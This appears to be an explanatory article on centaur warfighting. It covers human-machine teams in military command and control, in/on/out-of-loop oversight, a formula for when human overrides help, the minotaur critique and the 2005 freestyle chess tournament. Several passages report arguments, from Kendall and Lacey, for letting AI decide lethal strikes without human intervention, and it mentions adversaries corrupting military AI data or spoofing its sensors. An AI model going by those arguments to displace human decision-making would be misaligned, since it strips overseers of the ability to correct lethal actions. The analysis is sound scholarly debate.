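# Human-machine teams in command and control and the idea of centaur warfighting

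## What centaur warfighting means in command and control

Centaur warfighting is an arrangement in which machines inform and propose while humans direct and decide. It is named after the creature of Greek myth with a human head and torso on a horse's body. Supporters hold that it keeps people in charge of the use of force, and that a commander with a machine should outperform either one alone. Command and control (C2) is the authority to direct military forces, together with the staff, procedures and systems through which commanders exercise it. In C2, the machine supplies situational awareness (knowledge of what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next) and options from which the commander chooses.

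### How a headquarters decides

A headquarters exists because no commander can watch a whole battle or plan for every unit in it. The staff gathers reports from sensors and subordinate units to build a picture of the situation, then draws up and compares courses of action (COAs), each a possible plan for achieving the mission. The commander picks one, the staff turns it into orders, and everyone watches the result, which changes the picture and starts the work again. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), written mostly at the US Army's research laboratory, divides this work into command, which is making decisions and ordering action, and control, which is monitoring and steering that action through direction, feedback and information. The Army's full planning procedure has seven steps, and McDowell and colleagues consider current practice too linear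 and too slow for the wars they expect.

The normal planning cycle in air warfare is slow. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the order that assigns missions to aircraft usually covers 24 hours and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. About five such orders therefore exist at any moment: one being assessed, one being carried out and three in preparation. The Air Force handles most targets through this cycle, but it uses a faster procedure, called dynamic targeting, for those that cannot wait. Its six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

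### One decision, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a mobile missile launcher that nobody had planned to attack. Someone has to decide which aircraft, if any, should strike it.

Finding the launcher depends on commanders' earlier guidance about which targets matter and where sensors should look. Software now does much of the searching. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the US military's main AI-enabled targeting platform, whose lead software integrator is Palantir. Computer-vision models detect possible targets in live drone or satellite video, and a yellow box appears around each on the user's screen. The software supplies awareness of possible targets, but a human analyst still has to confirm that a box contains a launcher rather than a lorry.

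To fix the target, the staff turns more sensors on the launcher until they have firmly identified it and located it precisely enough to attack. They also estimate how long it will remain vulnerable. Software can merge the feeds on one map (the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024), but a person may have to decide whether to pull a second drone off other work to get a better look. The staff then tracks the launcher to keep it in view. If the sensors lose it, the staff goes back to fixing it, or even to finding it again.

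In the target step, the machine supplies options. According to the doctrine, this step can take the longest. Officers check the launcher against the rules of engagement, which are the directives on when and how forces may fight, and against the list of places they may not strike. They estimate the harm to civilians and match available aircraft to the effect they want. In public demonstrations of Maven, the user selects a detected target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons on measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. A recommendation algorithm can propose and rank the candidates. The Air Force's list of considerations includes weather, enemy defences, munitions, missions already in progress and the accuracy of the targeting data. An officer who accepts the top-ranked option needs to know which of these factors the ranking included.

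Choosing an aircraft usually means taking it off another task, so the officer is also deciding which planned target will not be struck. Someone with the authority to engage must then approve. The doctrine lets the commander of the air forces delegate this approval to the director of the operations centre or to the chief of its combat operations division. In the engage step, the staff confirms that the target is hostile and sends an order that the weapon's operator must receive and understand. In the assess step, sensors record the damage, software can help sort the data, and people decide whether to strike again.

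The human half of the centaur is therefore several people making several decisions, some of them before the launcher appeared. The machine makes none of these decisions, but it affects them. For example, nobody considers an aircraft that the software left off the list or a second launcher that it failed to mark.

Speed is the reason for accepting this. The doctrine acknowledges that a target may have to pass through the whole sequence in minutes, and that hurried staffs give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, and may send aircraft with the wrong munitions or without the usual jamming support. Software that did part of that analysis in seconds would reduce these problems.

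### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation describe the human's position relative to a loop, the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, Hinote (2024), a retired US Air Force general, gives the usual definitions. Humans are in the loop when they must agree to each decision before it takes effect, on the loop when the machine proceeds unless they stop it, and out of the loop when they start the system and take no further part. In the launcher example, an officer in the loop approves the strike order before it leaves the headquarters. An officer on the loop sees that the system has assigned an aircraft and has perhaps a minute to object. If the officer is out of the loop, the system sends the order and the officer learns of it afterwards.

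Basic centaur warfighting puts a human in the loop for any use of force. Hinote would give machines a larger role. He offers a list of hypotheses in which humans still decide whether to go to war, whether to permit lethal force and what limits to set on it, while humans and machines choose strategy together. Machines identify targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto, which would place the officer in the launcher case on the loop. Hinote also proposes his own position, "inside the loop", for people trained to notice when the algorithms drift from the commander's intent and to correct them while the fighting continues.

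These labels describe what a person is entitled to do, which may differ from what that person is able to do. *Autonomy and the Future Force* (2016), an article in a US Air Force journal, points out that a person who must override a system needs as much awareness and skill as they would need to do the task without it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that supervision on the loop turns into rubber-stamping under real conditions because decision times are short, machines work faster than people, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite other evidence. The same pressures could affect an officer in the loop who has forty approvals to give in an hour.

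The loop also separates two kinds of system that public debate often confuses. A decision-support system gathers, ranks or proposes and leaves the choice to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Both could use identical recognition software. The Pentagon presents Maven as decision support. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the US admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper went on to say that AI tools can cut work that took hours, or even days, to seconds. Both statements can be true, but the second leaves open how long a human now spends on the final decision.

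*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from the British defence institute RUSI and the American Special Competitive Studies Project, distinguishes human-machine collaboration from human-machine teaming. Collaboration aims to improve thinking, above all decision-making, while teaming aims to carry out complex tasks in physical space, as with an operator and a drone. Teaming in this sense requires feedback that changes the behaviour of both parties. The operator's instructions limit what the drone does, and the drone's own classification of a target changes what the operator does next. Artillery does not qualify, because a gun produces no information or behaviour of its own that its crew must allow for. By these definitions, most of what happens in a headquarters is collaboration. However, many writers use "human-machine team" wherever people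 and automated systems work on the same decision, and the guide sometimes does too.

### From the chessboard to the Pentagon

The term "centaur" came from chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he tried playing with a machine. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes the format, which he named "Advanced Chess". Each player had a PC running a chess program of his choice. The machine was meant to guard against tactical blunders while the human thought about strategy. Kasparov's opponent was Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculation. The match showed that a machine can level two players of unequal strength, but it did not test whether a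 player with a machine beats a machine, because no machine played alone.

A later event, a 2005 online tournament won by two amateurs with three computers, caught the Pentagon's attention. Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, cited it repeatedly in 2015 while promoting what he called the Third Offset strategy. An offset strategy counters an opponent's strength with something other than equal numbers. As Work explained in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), the United States had countered the Soviet Union's larger armies first with battlefield nuclear weapons and later with precision-guided ones. By 2015 Russia and China were approaching parity in guided weapons. The third offset relied on artificial intelligence and autonomy and had five parts: learning machines, human-machine collaboration in decisions, wearable and other aids for individual soldiers, combat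 teaming between people and unmanned systems, and semi-autonomous weapons linked by a network.

Work did not want to use centaurs for every task. He said that humans alone should decide when to use lethal force, but that defending against attacks at machine speed requires a machine. His example was Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where incoming rockets will land and does not intercept those that will fall on empty ground. He made the same exception for cyber defence.

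Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supplied the argument and popularised the name. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) urged militaries to learn from the "centaur" teams of advanced chess. He wrote that machines are fast and precise but fail badly in conditions their programmers did not foresee, while people adapt. A press note that November used the phrase "centaur warfighting", and a 2016 law-journal article was titled "Centaur Warfighting: The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation". American interest in combining people with machines predates the phrase, and War on the Rocks' *Man, the Machine, and War* traces it to the First World War. Sparrow and Henschke's *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023) proposes a rival term, predicting that machines will direct humans.

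Both men thought the advantage would lie mainly in people. In Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015), Scharre said that anyone can copy software, but the combination of people, training, doctrine and experimentation around it is "really hard to replicate". He meant this as a reason for American confidence, but it applies equally to an American unit trying to reproduce another's success.

### A claim that evidence can test

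Sources differ in how strongly they claim that human-machine teams outperform humans or machines alone. In the November press note *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, Scharre (2015) stated without qualification that hybrid teams were the best in chess and "will be the best in combat as well". Kaushal and colleagues write that combining human and machine strengths *can* create teams that outperform both. McDowell and colleagues treat such performance as a goal for future systems.

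All three versions involve the same comparison. Let H be the performance of the humans alone, M that of the machine alone and T that of the team, on the same decisions, with the same information and the same deadline. The centaur claim is that

T > max(H, M).

Researchers call this complementarity. It is a much stricter standard than T > H, which requires only that the machine helps. Work's best example of a centaur in service was the F-35 fighter, whose computers combine sensor data and display the result in the pilot's helmet. This example can support T > H at most, because there was no unmanned F-35 to compare it with.

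An invented example shows why the stronger claim is hard to meet. Suppose that over 100 new targets the staff alone would choose well 70 times and the software alone 80 times, and that both would choose well in 58 cases. Then only the staff is right in 12 cases, only the software is right in 22, and both are wrong in 8. A team that accepts every recommendation scores 80. To score higher, it must override the software in more of the 12 cases where only the staff is right than of the 22 where only the software is right. With perfect judgement about which to follow, it would score 92. A team that scores 76 has improved on the staff's 70, and its members may well feel that the software helped, but the software alone would have scored 80.

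Whether a human-machine team answers in time matters as much as whether it answers correctly. If a launcher will drive away in two minutes and an officer needs three to check the machine's recommendation, even a correct answer comes too late. The same officer working on next week's plan has time to catch errors. The case for centaur teams may therefore hold for planning but not for air defence, and a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

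War also has no agreed measure of success, as chess does. A strike can be fast and accurate and still hit something that did not matter, so any test needs a definition of a good decision. M also changes over time. In Scharre and Sparrow's *AI* (2023), a podcast of the US Army War College, Scharre said that chess programs had become so strong that the human "just gets in the way". If the same happened in some part of command, Work's principle that only humans should decide on lethal force could still be defended, but only on legal and moral grounds, not on the promise of better performance.

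## Theoretical arguments for and against dividing the work

The early case for centaur teams rested more on reasoning about how people and machines fail than on trials in command. If they fail in different situations, a team that gives each decision to the member better suited to it should do better than either alone. Critics doubt that the human will know when to step in, and some doubt that the human will remain in charge at all.

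### Brittle machines and flexible people

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that two common intuitions about automation are both correct and have the same cause. Machines are reliable, as autopilots are, but they also go wrong in stupid ways, as when an alarm clock mistakenly set for the evening does not ring in the morning. Both happen because an automated system does exactly what its programmers told it to do. It is fast and consistent in conditions they foresaw, but "brittle" outside them because, unlike a person, it cannot notice that its instructions no longer fit. Scharre concludes that there is no need to choose between humans and machines.

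To decide who should do what, he separates three roles that people play in using today's weapons. An essential operator does something the weapon needs to work properly. A moral agent judges whether force is appropriate, for example whether destroying a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. A fail-safe intervenes when the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

One officer can be a weapon's operator, moral agent and fail-safe at once. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft set out to attack a mobile radar in Serbia with a missile that an officer steered by watching the view from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. A satellite-guided bomb would not have needed anyone to steer it, but a crew that could see the target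 and abort the attack would still have been moral agents and fail-safes. Scharre expects machines to take over the operator's role in many weapons, and to do it better than people, but he thinks the other two roles will be far harder to automate.

His model is C-RAM, a gun system that defends American bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars find and track incoming rounds, and its software marks zones around friendly aircraft where the gun may not fire. The human operator, who does not aim the gun, confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the shot.

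Scharre's reason for requiring human approval of each shot comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure sets off the next before anyone can react. Human approval loosens the coupling, much as a trading halt does in a financial market. Without that approval, a faulty weapon could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same fault could fail at the same time.

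A human fail-safe matters in headquarters too. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Scharre comments that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

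Scharre attached conditions to dividing the work. Operators need training that makes them exercise judgement and a culture that holds them responsible, or they will be in the loop "in name only". They also need time. He noted in 2016 that in chess games that allowed only 30 to 60 seconds a move, the human partner added nothing and could do harm. He expected this threshold to rise as computers improved, until a human would add nothing however long the game lasted. He compared fast chess to defence against a mass of incoming missiles, where he accepted that people may be too slow to approve each shot.

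### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide the work differently, by splitting the decision itself into four components: data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the information available, so it covers recognising an object in an image as well as forecasting. Judgement means specifying the payoffs, or deciding what matters and how much. For the mobile missile launcher, "that vehicle is a launcher" and "it will leave within ten minutes" are predictions, while deciding that its destruction justifies taking an aircraft off another mission is a judgement. More data may inform that judgement but cannot settle it, because the answer depends on what the commander and the government want.

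Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, conclude that greater military reliance on AI will make the human element in war more important. They base this on an economic argument about things that are used together. When bread becomes cheaper, for example, people buy more butter. Machine learning has made prediction easier, and someone has to decide what each new prediction is for, so demand for judgement should rise.

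One exception is when people can say precisely in advance which action should follow from which prediction, because they can then make the judgement once and let machines apply it many times. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, describes one of the pair's examples, in which the mining company Rio Tinto runs self-driving trucks on sites with plentiful, predictable traffic data and people rarely need to step in. Iron Dome's rule of ignoring rockets that will fall on empty ground is a military example. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgement is.

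| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement defined in advance** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | Human-machine teams (intelligence, planning) | Humans have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Human-machine teams therefore suit only part of the work, and even there Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to spend much effort guiding and checking the machines. Others would use these teams more widely. *Strategic Centaurs*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, recommends them for strategic headquarters and predicts faster and more accurate decisions there.

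The theory explains why people remain necessary, but it does not show that they will judge well. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that psychological biases, strained alliances and quarrels between soldiers and politicians all impair judgment. The theory also does not imply that people should second-guess the software's predictions. A commander could decide what is worth attacking and leave every identification to software, and this might work better than having officers overrule the software whenever they felt unsure.

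The boundary between human and machine work may also move. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* observes that generative AI tools now appear to outperform humans in creative functions, which earlier writers had assigned to humans. Lindsay himself has asked when militaries will automate judgement and whether parts of it can never be automated. A machine that can rank war aims sensibly still lacks the authority to set them, but that is a separate objection from saying it cannot do the work.

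### When an override helps

Suppose a machine makes a series of recommendations, each right or wrong, and a person accepts or changes each one. Whether the person's changes improve accuracy depends on three numbers: the probability m that the machine is right, the share f of its right recommendations that the person wrongly overrides, and the share c of its wrong recommendations that the person corrects.

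The team gets a decision right if the machine is right and the person leaves the answer alone, which happens with probability m(1 − f). It also gets the decision right if the machine is wrong and the person corrects it, with probability (1 − m)c. Team accuracy is therefore

T = m(1 − f) + (1 − m)c.

Subtracting the machine's own accuracy gives the person's net contribution:

T − m = (1 − m)c − mf.

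The team beats the machine only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − m)c is greater than mf. For a given c, f must therefore be below c(1 − m)/m.

In the earlier example of 100 targets, the software was right about 80, and the staff alone would have been right about 12 of the other 20. If the staff corrects all 12, c is 0.6. The team then beats the software alone only if the staff spoils fewer than 12 of the 80 right answers, so f must stay below 15%.

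Keeping c at 0.6 and changing only the quality of the machine gives the following results.

| Machine accuracy | f must stay below | Team accuracy if f is 5% | Change from machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 81% | +21 points |
| 90% | 6.7% | 91.5% | +1.5 points |
| 97% | 1.9% | about 94% | about −3 points |

The person in this table is equally skilled in every row, catching three in five of the machine's errors and wrongly changing one in twenty of its correct answers. This person greatly improves the results of a mediocre machine but worsens those of an excellent one.

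The condition can also be written as c/f > m/(1 − m). With a machine that is right 60% of the time, the person must be more than 1.5 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% the required ratio is 9, and at 97% it is about 32. The possible gain also shrinks as the machine improves. Someone who corrected 60% of errors and never changed a right answer would add 24 percentage points to the accuracy of the 60% machine but only 1.8 to that of the 97% machine.

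To tell right answers from wrong ones that reliably, a person usually needs information that the machine did not use. Petrov had such information because he had an idea of what a nuclear attack would look like. An officer who looks at the same video as the software, for less time, has much less to go on. Telling such an officer to be more sceptical is unlikely to help, because a suspicious person changes more right answers, as well as more wrong ones, than a trusting person does. Laboratory experiments have measured how people make this trade-off.

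### What the accuracy formula omits

The formula counts a right answer even if it comes too late. The 90% machine and the person in the table have a combined accuracy of 91.5%. If checking makes more than about one decision in sixty miss its deadline, and the machine alone would always have been on time, the team falls below the machine's 90%.

It also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose that letting a wrong recommendation through does 20 times as much harm as vetoing a right one. The limit on f is then 20 times as high, and for the 97% machine it rises from 1.9% to about 37%. A ratio like that could suit a planned strike on a building, where a mistaken veto delays the strike by a day and a mistaken approval kills a family. It is harder to justify for C-RAM, where a mistaken veto lets a mortar round land on the base. A person can therefore be worth keeping even if they lower the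 team's accuracy, provided that their mistakes do much less harm than the ones they prevent.

Averages also hide rare disasters. Scharre points out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces might seem safe to a policymaker. A campaign with millions of encounters with friendly forces would still produce hundreds of such attacks.

An enemy can make the software less accurate. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists ways to turn an opponent's reliance on autonomy into a weakness, including corrupting its data, feeding its sensors deceptive inputs and manipulating its behaviour. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. For example, software might be right 97% of the time in exercises but only 60% of the time once the enemy has learned to disguise its launchers. The staff could then spoil up to 40%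 of the right answers without making the results worse overall. But they would have rightly learned from the exercises to leave the software alone, and they may not discover the change until several strikes have gone wrong.

Humans offer some protection against false instructions. Scharre notes that soldiers could dismiss a radio order to attack friendly forces as an enemy ruse, and could recognise that the coordinates they were told to strike were their own base. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the enemy to target the people as well. If an AI-equipped force depends on human judgement to be effective, disinformation, subversion and attacks on the cohesion of alliances become more attractive.

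Finally, the definition of a right answer may leave out restraint. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the laws of war better than people do. Those laws permit attacks on legitimate targets but don't require them, and a human can choose to hold fire. Under the formula, an officer who spared a lawful target out of mercy would have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

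Humans can exercise judgement over the use of force without approving every shot. Deveraux (2026) argues that US policy should define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Commanders at several levels make choices before then, including whether to activate the weapon.

### The ironies of automation

The table kept c at 0.6 as the machine improved. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that this is possible. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then leave that operator the tasks they could not automate. These are mostly watching for failures and taking over when one occurs.

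People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cited research showing that they cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Taking over is harder still, because manual skills fade without use, and so does the ability to recall the right knowledge quickly. An operator who has only been watching a plant must also work out during the emergency what state it is in and what it is likely to do next, which an operator running it by hand would already know. Because the automation handles everything routine, the situations that reach the human are unusual and call for more skill than the job did before automation.

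She also saw that the first people to monitor an automated plant relied on skills they had acquired by running it manually, which their successors would not have. She concluded that the best automated systems, which need human intervention least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

An officer who reviews 1,000 recommendations will meet about 400 errors if the machine is right 60% of the time, but only about 30 if it is right 97% of the time. With so few errors to practice on, the officer could become worse at spotting them. If this reduced c from 0.6 to 0.2, the limit on f for the better machine would fall from 1.9% to 0.6%, leaving the officer less room for mistakes of their own.

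Sparrow applied the same worry to generals in his podcast with Scharre. An army might hand command to machines and plan to return to human generals if the enemy's machines proved better, but Sparrow doubted that generals who never fought real wars would still have the skills. One answer is that officers already spend most of their careers at peace and learn through exercises, so an army could keep its staffs in practice by making them plan without software or by planting errors for them to find. Bainbridge also recommended simulators, but warned that nobody can simulate a fault they have not foreseen.

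### Centaurs or minotaurs

Scharre divides the work on the assumption that people will keep the higher cognitive tasks while machines take the rest. Sparrow and his fellow philosopher Adam Henschke expect nearly the opposite in much of war. In the abstract of their article, they predict teams of humans "under the control, supervision, or command of artificial intelligence".

Early AI researchers assumed that chess and mathematics would be the hard problems for machines, but seeing, walking and handling objects turned out to be harder. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* infers that machines will replace people who plan and direct before they replace people who lift, climb and repair. Software already directs some civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, it tells workers what to collect and where to find it, and the storage system is so complicated that they could not find the goods without the software.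 Many lorry drivers follow routes that an algorithm assigns while sensors report on their driving.

War on land and at sea involves plenty of similar work. Crews have to haul and load guns, clear buildings and service ships' engines, often in mud, snow or cramped spaces. Identifying and ranking targets is easier to automate. If soldiers carry and load the weapons while machines choose the targets and aim, the team is already a minotaur. Sparrow and Henschke think military writers have overlooked this because drones were the early success of military robotics, and the air has few obstacles to climb over or objects to pick up.

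Soldiers could come to defer to machines without any general ordering it. A soldier's headset might mark a figure in a doorway as a threat, using data from drones, satellites and other soldiers' cameras, while the soldier can see only one street. Ignoring the warning might well be a mistake, and it could get comrades killed. Once the software has proved reliable, its advice will feel like an order, and the military may eventually treat it as one. Competition speeds this up, because if armies that defer to machines act faster and win, others will have to copy them.

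The two philosophers argue that if the human in the loop is unlikely ever to contradict the machine, the team is a minotaur regardless of its rules. They suspect this is true of C-RAM, an existing weapon that Scharre had offered as his model centaur.

Sparrow and Henschke argue that minotaur teams might reduce attacks on friendly forces and expose soldiers to less danger, and that commanders have a duty to seek both. They consider the objection that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to die and so treats them as mere tools. They reply that human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes and sometimes sacrifice them. Even so, they find it hard to shake the sense that something is wrong with giving a machine the authority to send people to die.

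In the podcast, Scharre and Sparrow disagreed less than their metaphors suggest. Scharre called the minotaur a compelling image and agreed that machines had turned out to be better at office work than at emptying a wastepaper basket. His main reply was that people choose how to use a technology, as China and the United States have done in adopting facial recognition in very different ways. He was willing to assign tasks that require only accuracy to whichever does them better, human or machine. He thought some other tasks might belong to humans because machines *should not* do them, even if they could. He said that decisions about the use of force are the essence of the military profession.

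Sparrow shared the moral concern but doubted that an army at war would have much choice. If an adversary hands command to machines and starts winning, the objection that obeying machines is dehumanising will persuade few people. He also distrusted the centaur as a sales pitch, since vendors promise to take away routine work because professionals don't want software that does the part of their job they love. Yet when he asked people who predicted that AI would outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, few said yes.

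The performance dispute is therefore about whether teams led by machines beat teams led by people, which neither side had tested in command. Sparrow and Henschke base their argument on examples from warehouses, lorries and games, and they concede that war games do not yet represent real forces and terrain accurately enough for success in them to carry over to real operations. They also admit that the contrast between minotaurs and centaurs is overdrawn. A squad that takes directions from software may look like a minotaur, while the brigade above it, whose human commander set the software's task, looks like a centaur.

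### Speed without orientation

The competitive pressure towards minotaurs comes largely from speed, but James Johnson, a scholar of military AI, questions how much speed matters. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) returns to the American military theorist John Boyd, who described conflict as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Militaries often take Boyd's idea to mean only that they should complete the cycle faster than the enemy. Johnson argues that this neglects orientation, which Boyd considered the most important step.

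In Boyd's account, orientation is the view of the world that a person brings to a situation. It comes from inheritance, culture, past experience and unfolding events, and it shapes what a commander notices, how they interpret it and which actions occur to them. A staff that automates the rest of the cycle but neglects orientation will make its mistakes sooner. For example, software might find a missile launcher and match an aircraft to it in seconds, but a commander needs orientation to ask why the enemy left it in the open or whether destroying it would wreck the ceasefire talks.

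Johnson disagrees with Goldfarb and Lindsay about whether orientation belongs on the human or the machine side of the boundary. Goldfarb and Lindsay group it with prediction, the part of the decision that machines are making easier. Johnson argues that it includes politics, ethics and purpose, and so overlaps heavily with judgement. He doubts that any clean boundary will hold, because even when a human makes the final decision, software has selected what that person sees. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system which does not disclose what it has left out gains power over a person's "cognitive intake". The problem gets worse when a situation is demanding and time is short, because people are then more likely to defer to machines, according to studies Johnson cites.

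Johnson concludes that AI cannot reliably complement humans in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them, which is a much stronger claim than theirs. Part of his support for it is dated. He describes algorithms that learn from fixed datasets and lack creativity, which fits the generative tools in *Neocentaur* less well than the systems he had in mind. He also grants that human intuition produces biases and blind spots. But his point about who frames the decision does not depend on machines being weak, because a staff that receives excellent machine-drafted summaries has more reason to stop building its own picture of the situation.

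Johnson sees mission command as another way to gain speed. A commander states the intent and leaves subordinates to choose how to achieve it. Because they share an outlook and trust one another, they can act without waiting for approval. Boyd had warned that the fast rhythm of lower levels must fit within the slower rhythm of higher ones, or the whole force will lose coherence. Similarly, INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from the US National Defense University, predicts that command advantage will come less from speeding up individual decision cycles than from keeping the commander's intent, the institution's understanding and the computers' work aligned as conditions change.

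### Letting the machine act

By 2026, some prominent figures were prepared to abandon the centaur model in at least part of war. Former US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told a roundtable in July 2026 that once AI is "doing a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", the AI should do it (Stassis, 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*).

Kendall's rule compares the machine with the person, M with H, and leaves out the team. In the example of 100 targets, the software would pass this test, even though a team that always knew whom to follow would do better. Outperforming the person justifies removing them only if the machine also outperforms the team. Very accurate machines will often do so, as the limits on f show, but this has to be established separately. Someone must also decide what counts as a better job of choosing whom to kill, which is a judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense.

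The military historian James Lacey (2026) goes further in *Humanity's Last Order*. He predicts that AI will entirely control at least the most decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and that any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose. Both predictions assume artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as humans. He expects it by 2035 even on cautious assumptions. Scharre also thinks the pace of war could exceed what humans can manage, but he told 80,000 Hours that this might take several decades.

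In Lacey's future, people still command, but the intent they set beforehand becomes decisive because nobody can intervene usefully once machines are fighting at their own speed. This amounts to mission command with machines as the subordinates. Goldfarb and Lindsay would object that people can specify judgement in advance only for situations they can define, and that war produces many situations they can't define. Lacey's assumption of general intelligence is meant to remove that difficulty, since such a machine could work out what the commander would have wanted. A machine that could do this in circumstances nobody foresaw would no longer be brittle in Scharre's sense, and the performance case for a human fail-safe would largely disappear. But if the machine misjudges what the commander would have wanted, the mistake will spread at machine speed and nobody will be in a position to stop it.

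Lacey's third proposition is that military professionals will need as deep an understanding of war as humanly possible. This follows from the other two, because an order that nobody can correct has to be right when the commander gives it. It also raises Bainbridge's problem, because officers would have to acquire that understanding while machines did most of the work from which earlier generations learned it.

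## Freestyle chess from 2005 to the present

Human-machine teams have played thousands of recorded chess games, some of them against machines playing alone, and every game has a clear result. In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like, including engines, the programs that analyse and play chess. Robert Work cited the 2005 freestyle tournament when he promoted the Third Offset. It was the first in a series of eight, and the evidence from later events is less favourable to centaurs.

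### The 2005 tournament

The PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament was named after its sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele*, which ran it on an internet chess server. Entrants could consult engines, books, friends or grandmasters. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), 48 entrants from 20 countries played in the qualifier. The best joined titled players and leading computer teams in an eight-round main event in early June, and eight entrants advanced to knockout matches of four games each. In the main event and the knockout, each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move.

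Most people expected the winner to be Hydra, a chess supercomputer that the PAL Group was developing. The group entered two versions. A 16-processor machine played alone and scored 3.5 points out of 8, and a 32-processor machine with some human help scored 4. Neither reached the quarter-finals, but the Hydra team had installed the larger machine only two days before the event and had not fully tested it. Dieb Fritz, a four-processor server that ran commercial engines without human intervention, scored 5 and qualified after a tie-break.

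An entrant called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main event with 6.5 out of 8, finishing a full point ahead of the field both times. Its members stayed anonymous, and many spectators assumed that a grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, was helping. Six of the other quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. On 15 June, four days before the final, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world. It cited the quarter-final in which the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, using a weaker computer, outclassed Dieb Fritz.

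ZackS then knocked out Kosyrev and beat another Russian grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov, by 2.5 to 1.5 in the final. Dobrov also had computers and a partner rated above 2600. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and about 1400. Kasparov denied any involvement.

Chess ratings predict scores. A player whose rating is D points higher than an opponent's can expect to take this share of the points:

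E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points above the two amateurs who won. Without computers, either amateur could have expected to score about one point in 300 games against those grandmasters.

### How the winners chose their moves

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary personal computers and relied mainly on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. At each turn they usually started with three or fewer candidate moves, which came from their own experience or were rated highly by both engines. Stephen and Cramton then explored different lines from these moves. When either found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the two engines' evaluations before moving.

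This procedure helped with what they considered the main weakness of engines, the horizon effect. Engines of that period searched a limited number of moves ahead and could miss anything that happened later. A person could make the engine look further along a promising line by playing it forward and restarting the search from the new position. The pair had also studied how each engine evaluated different kinds of position, so they knew when to distrust its evaluation.

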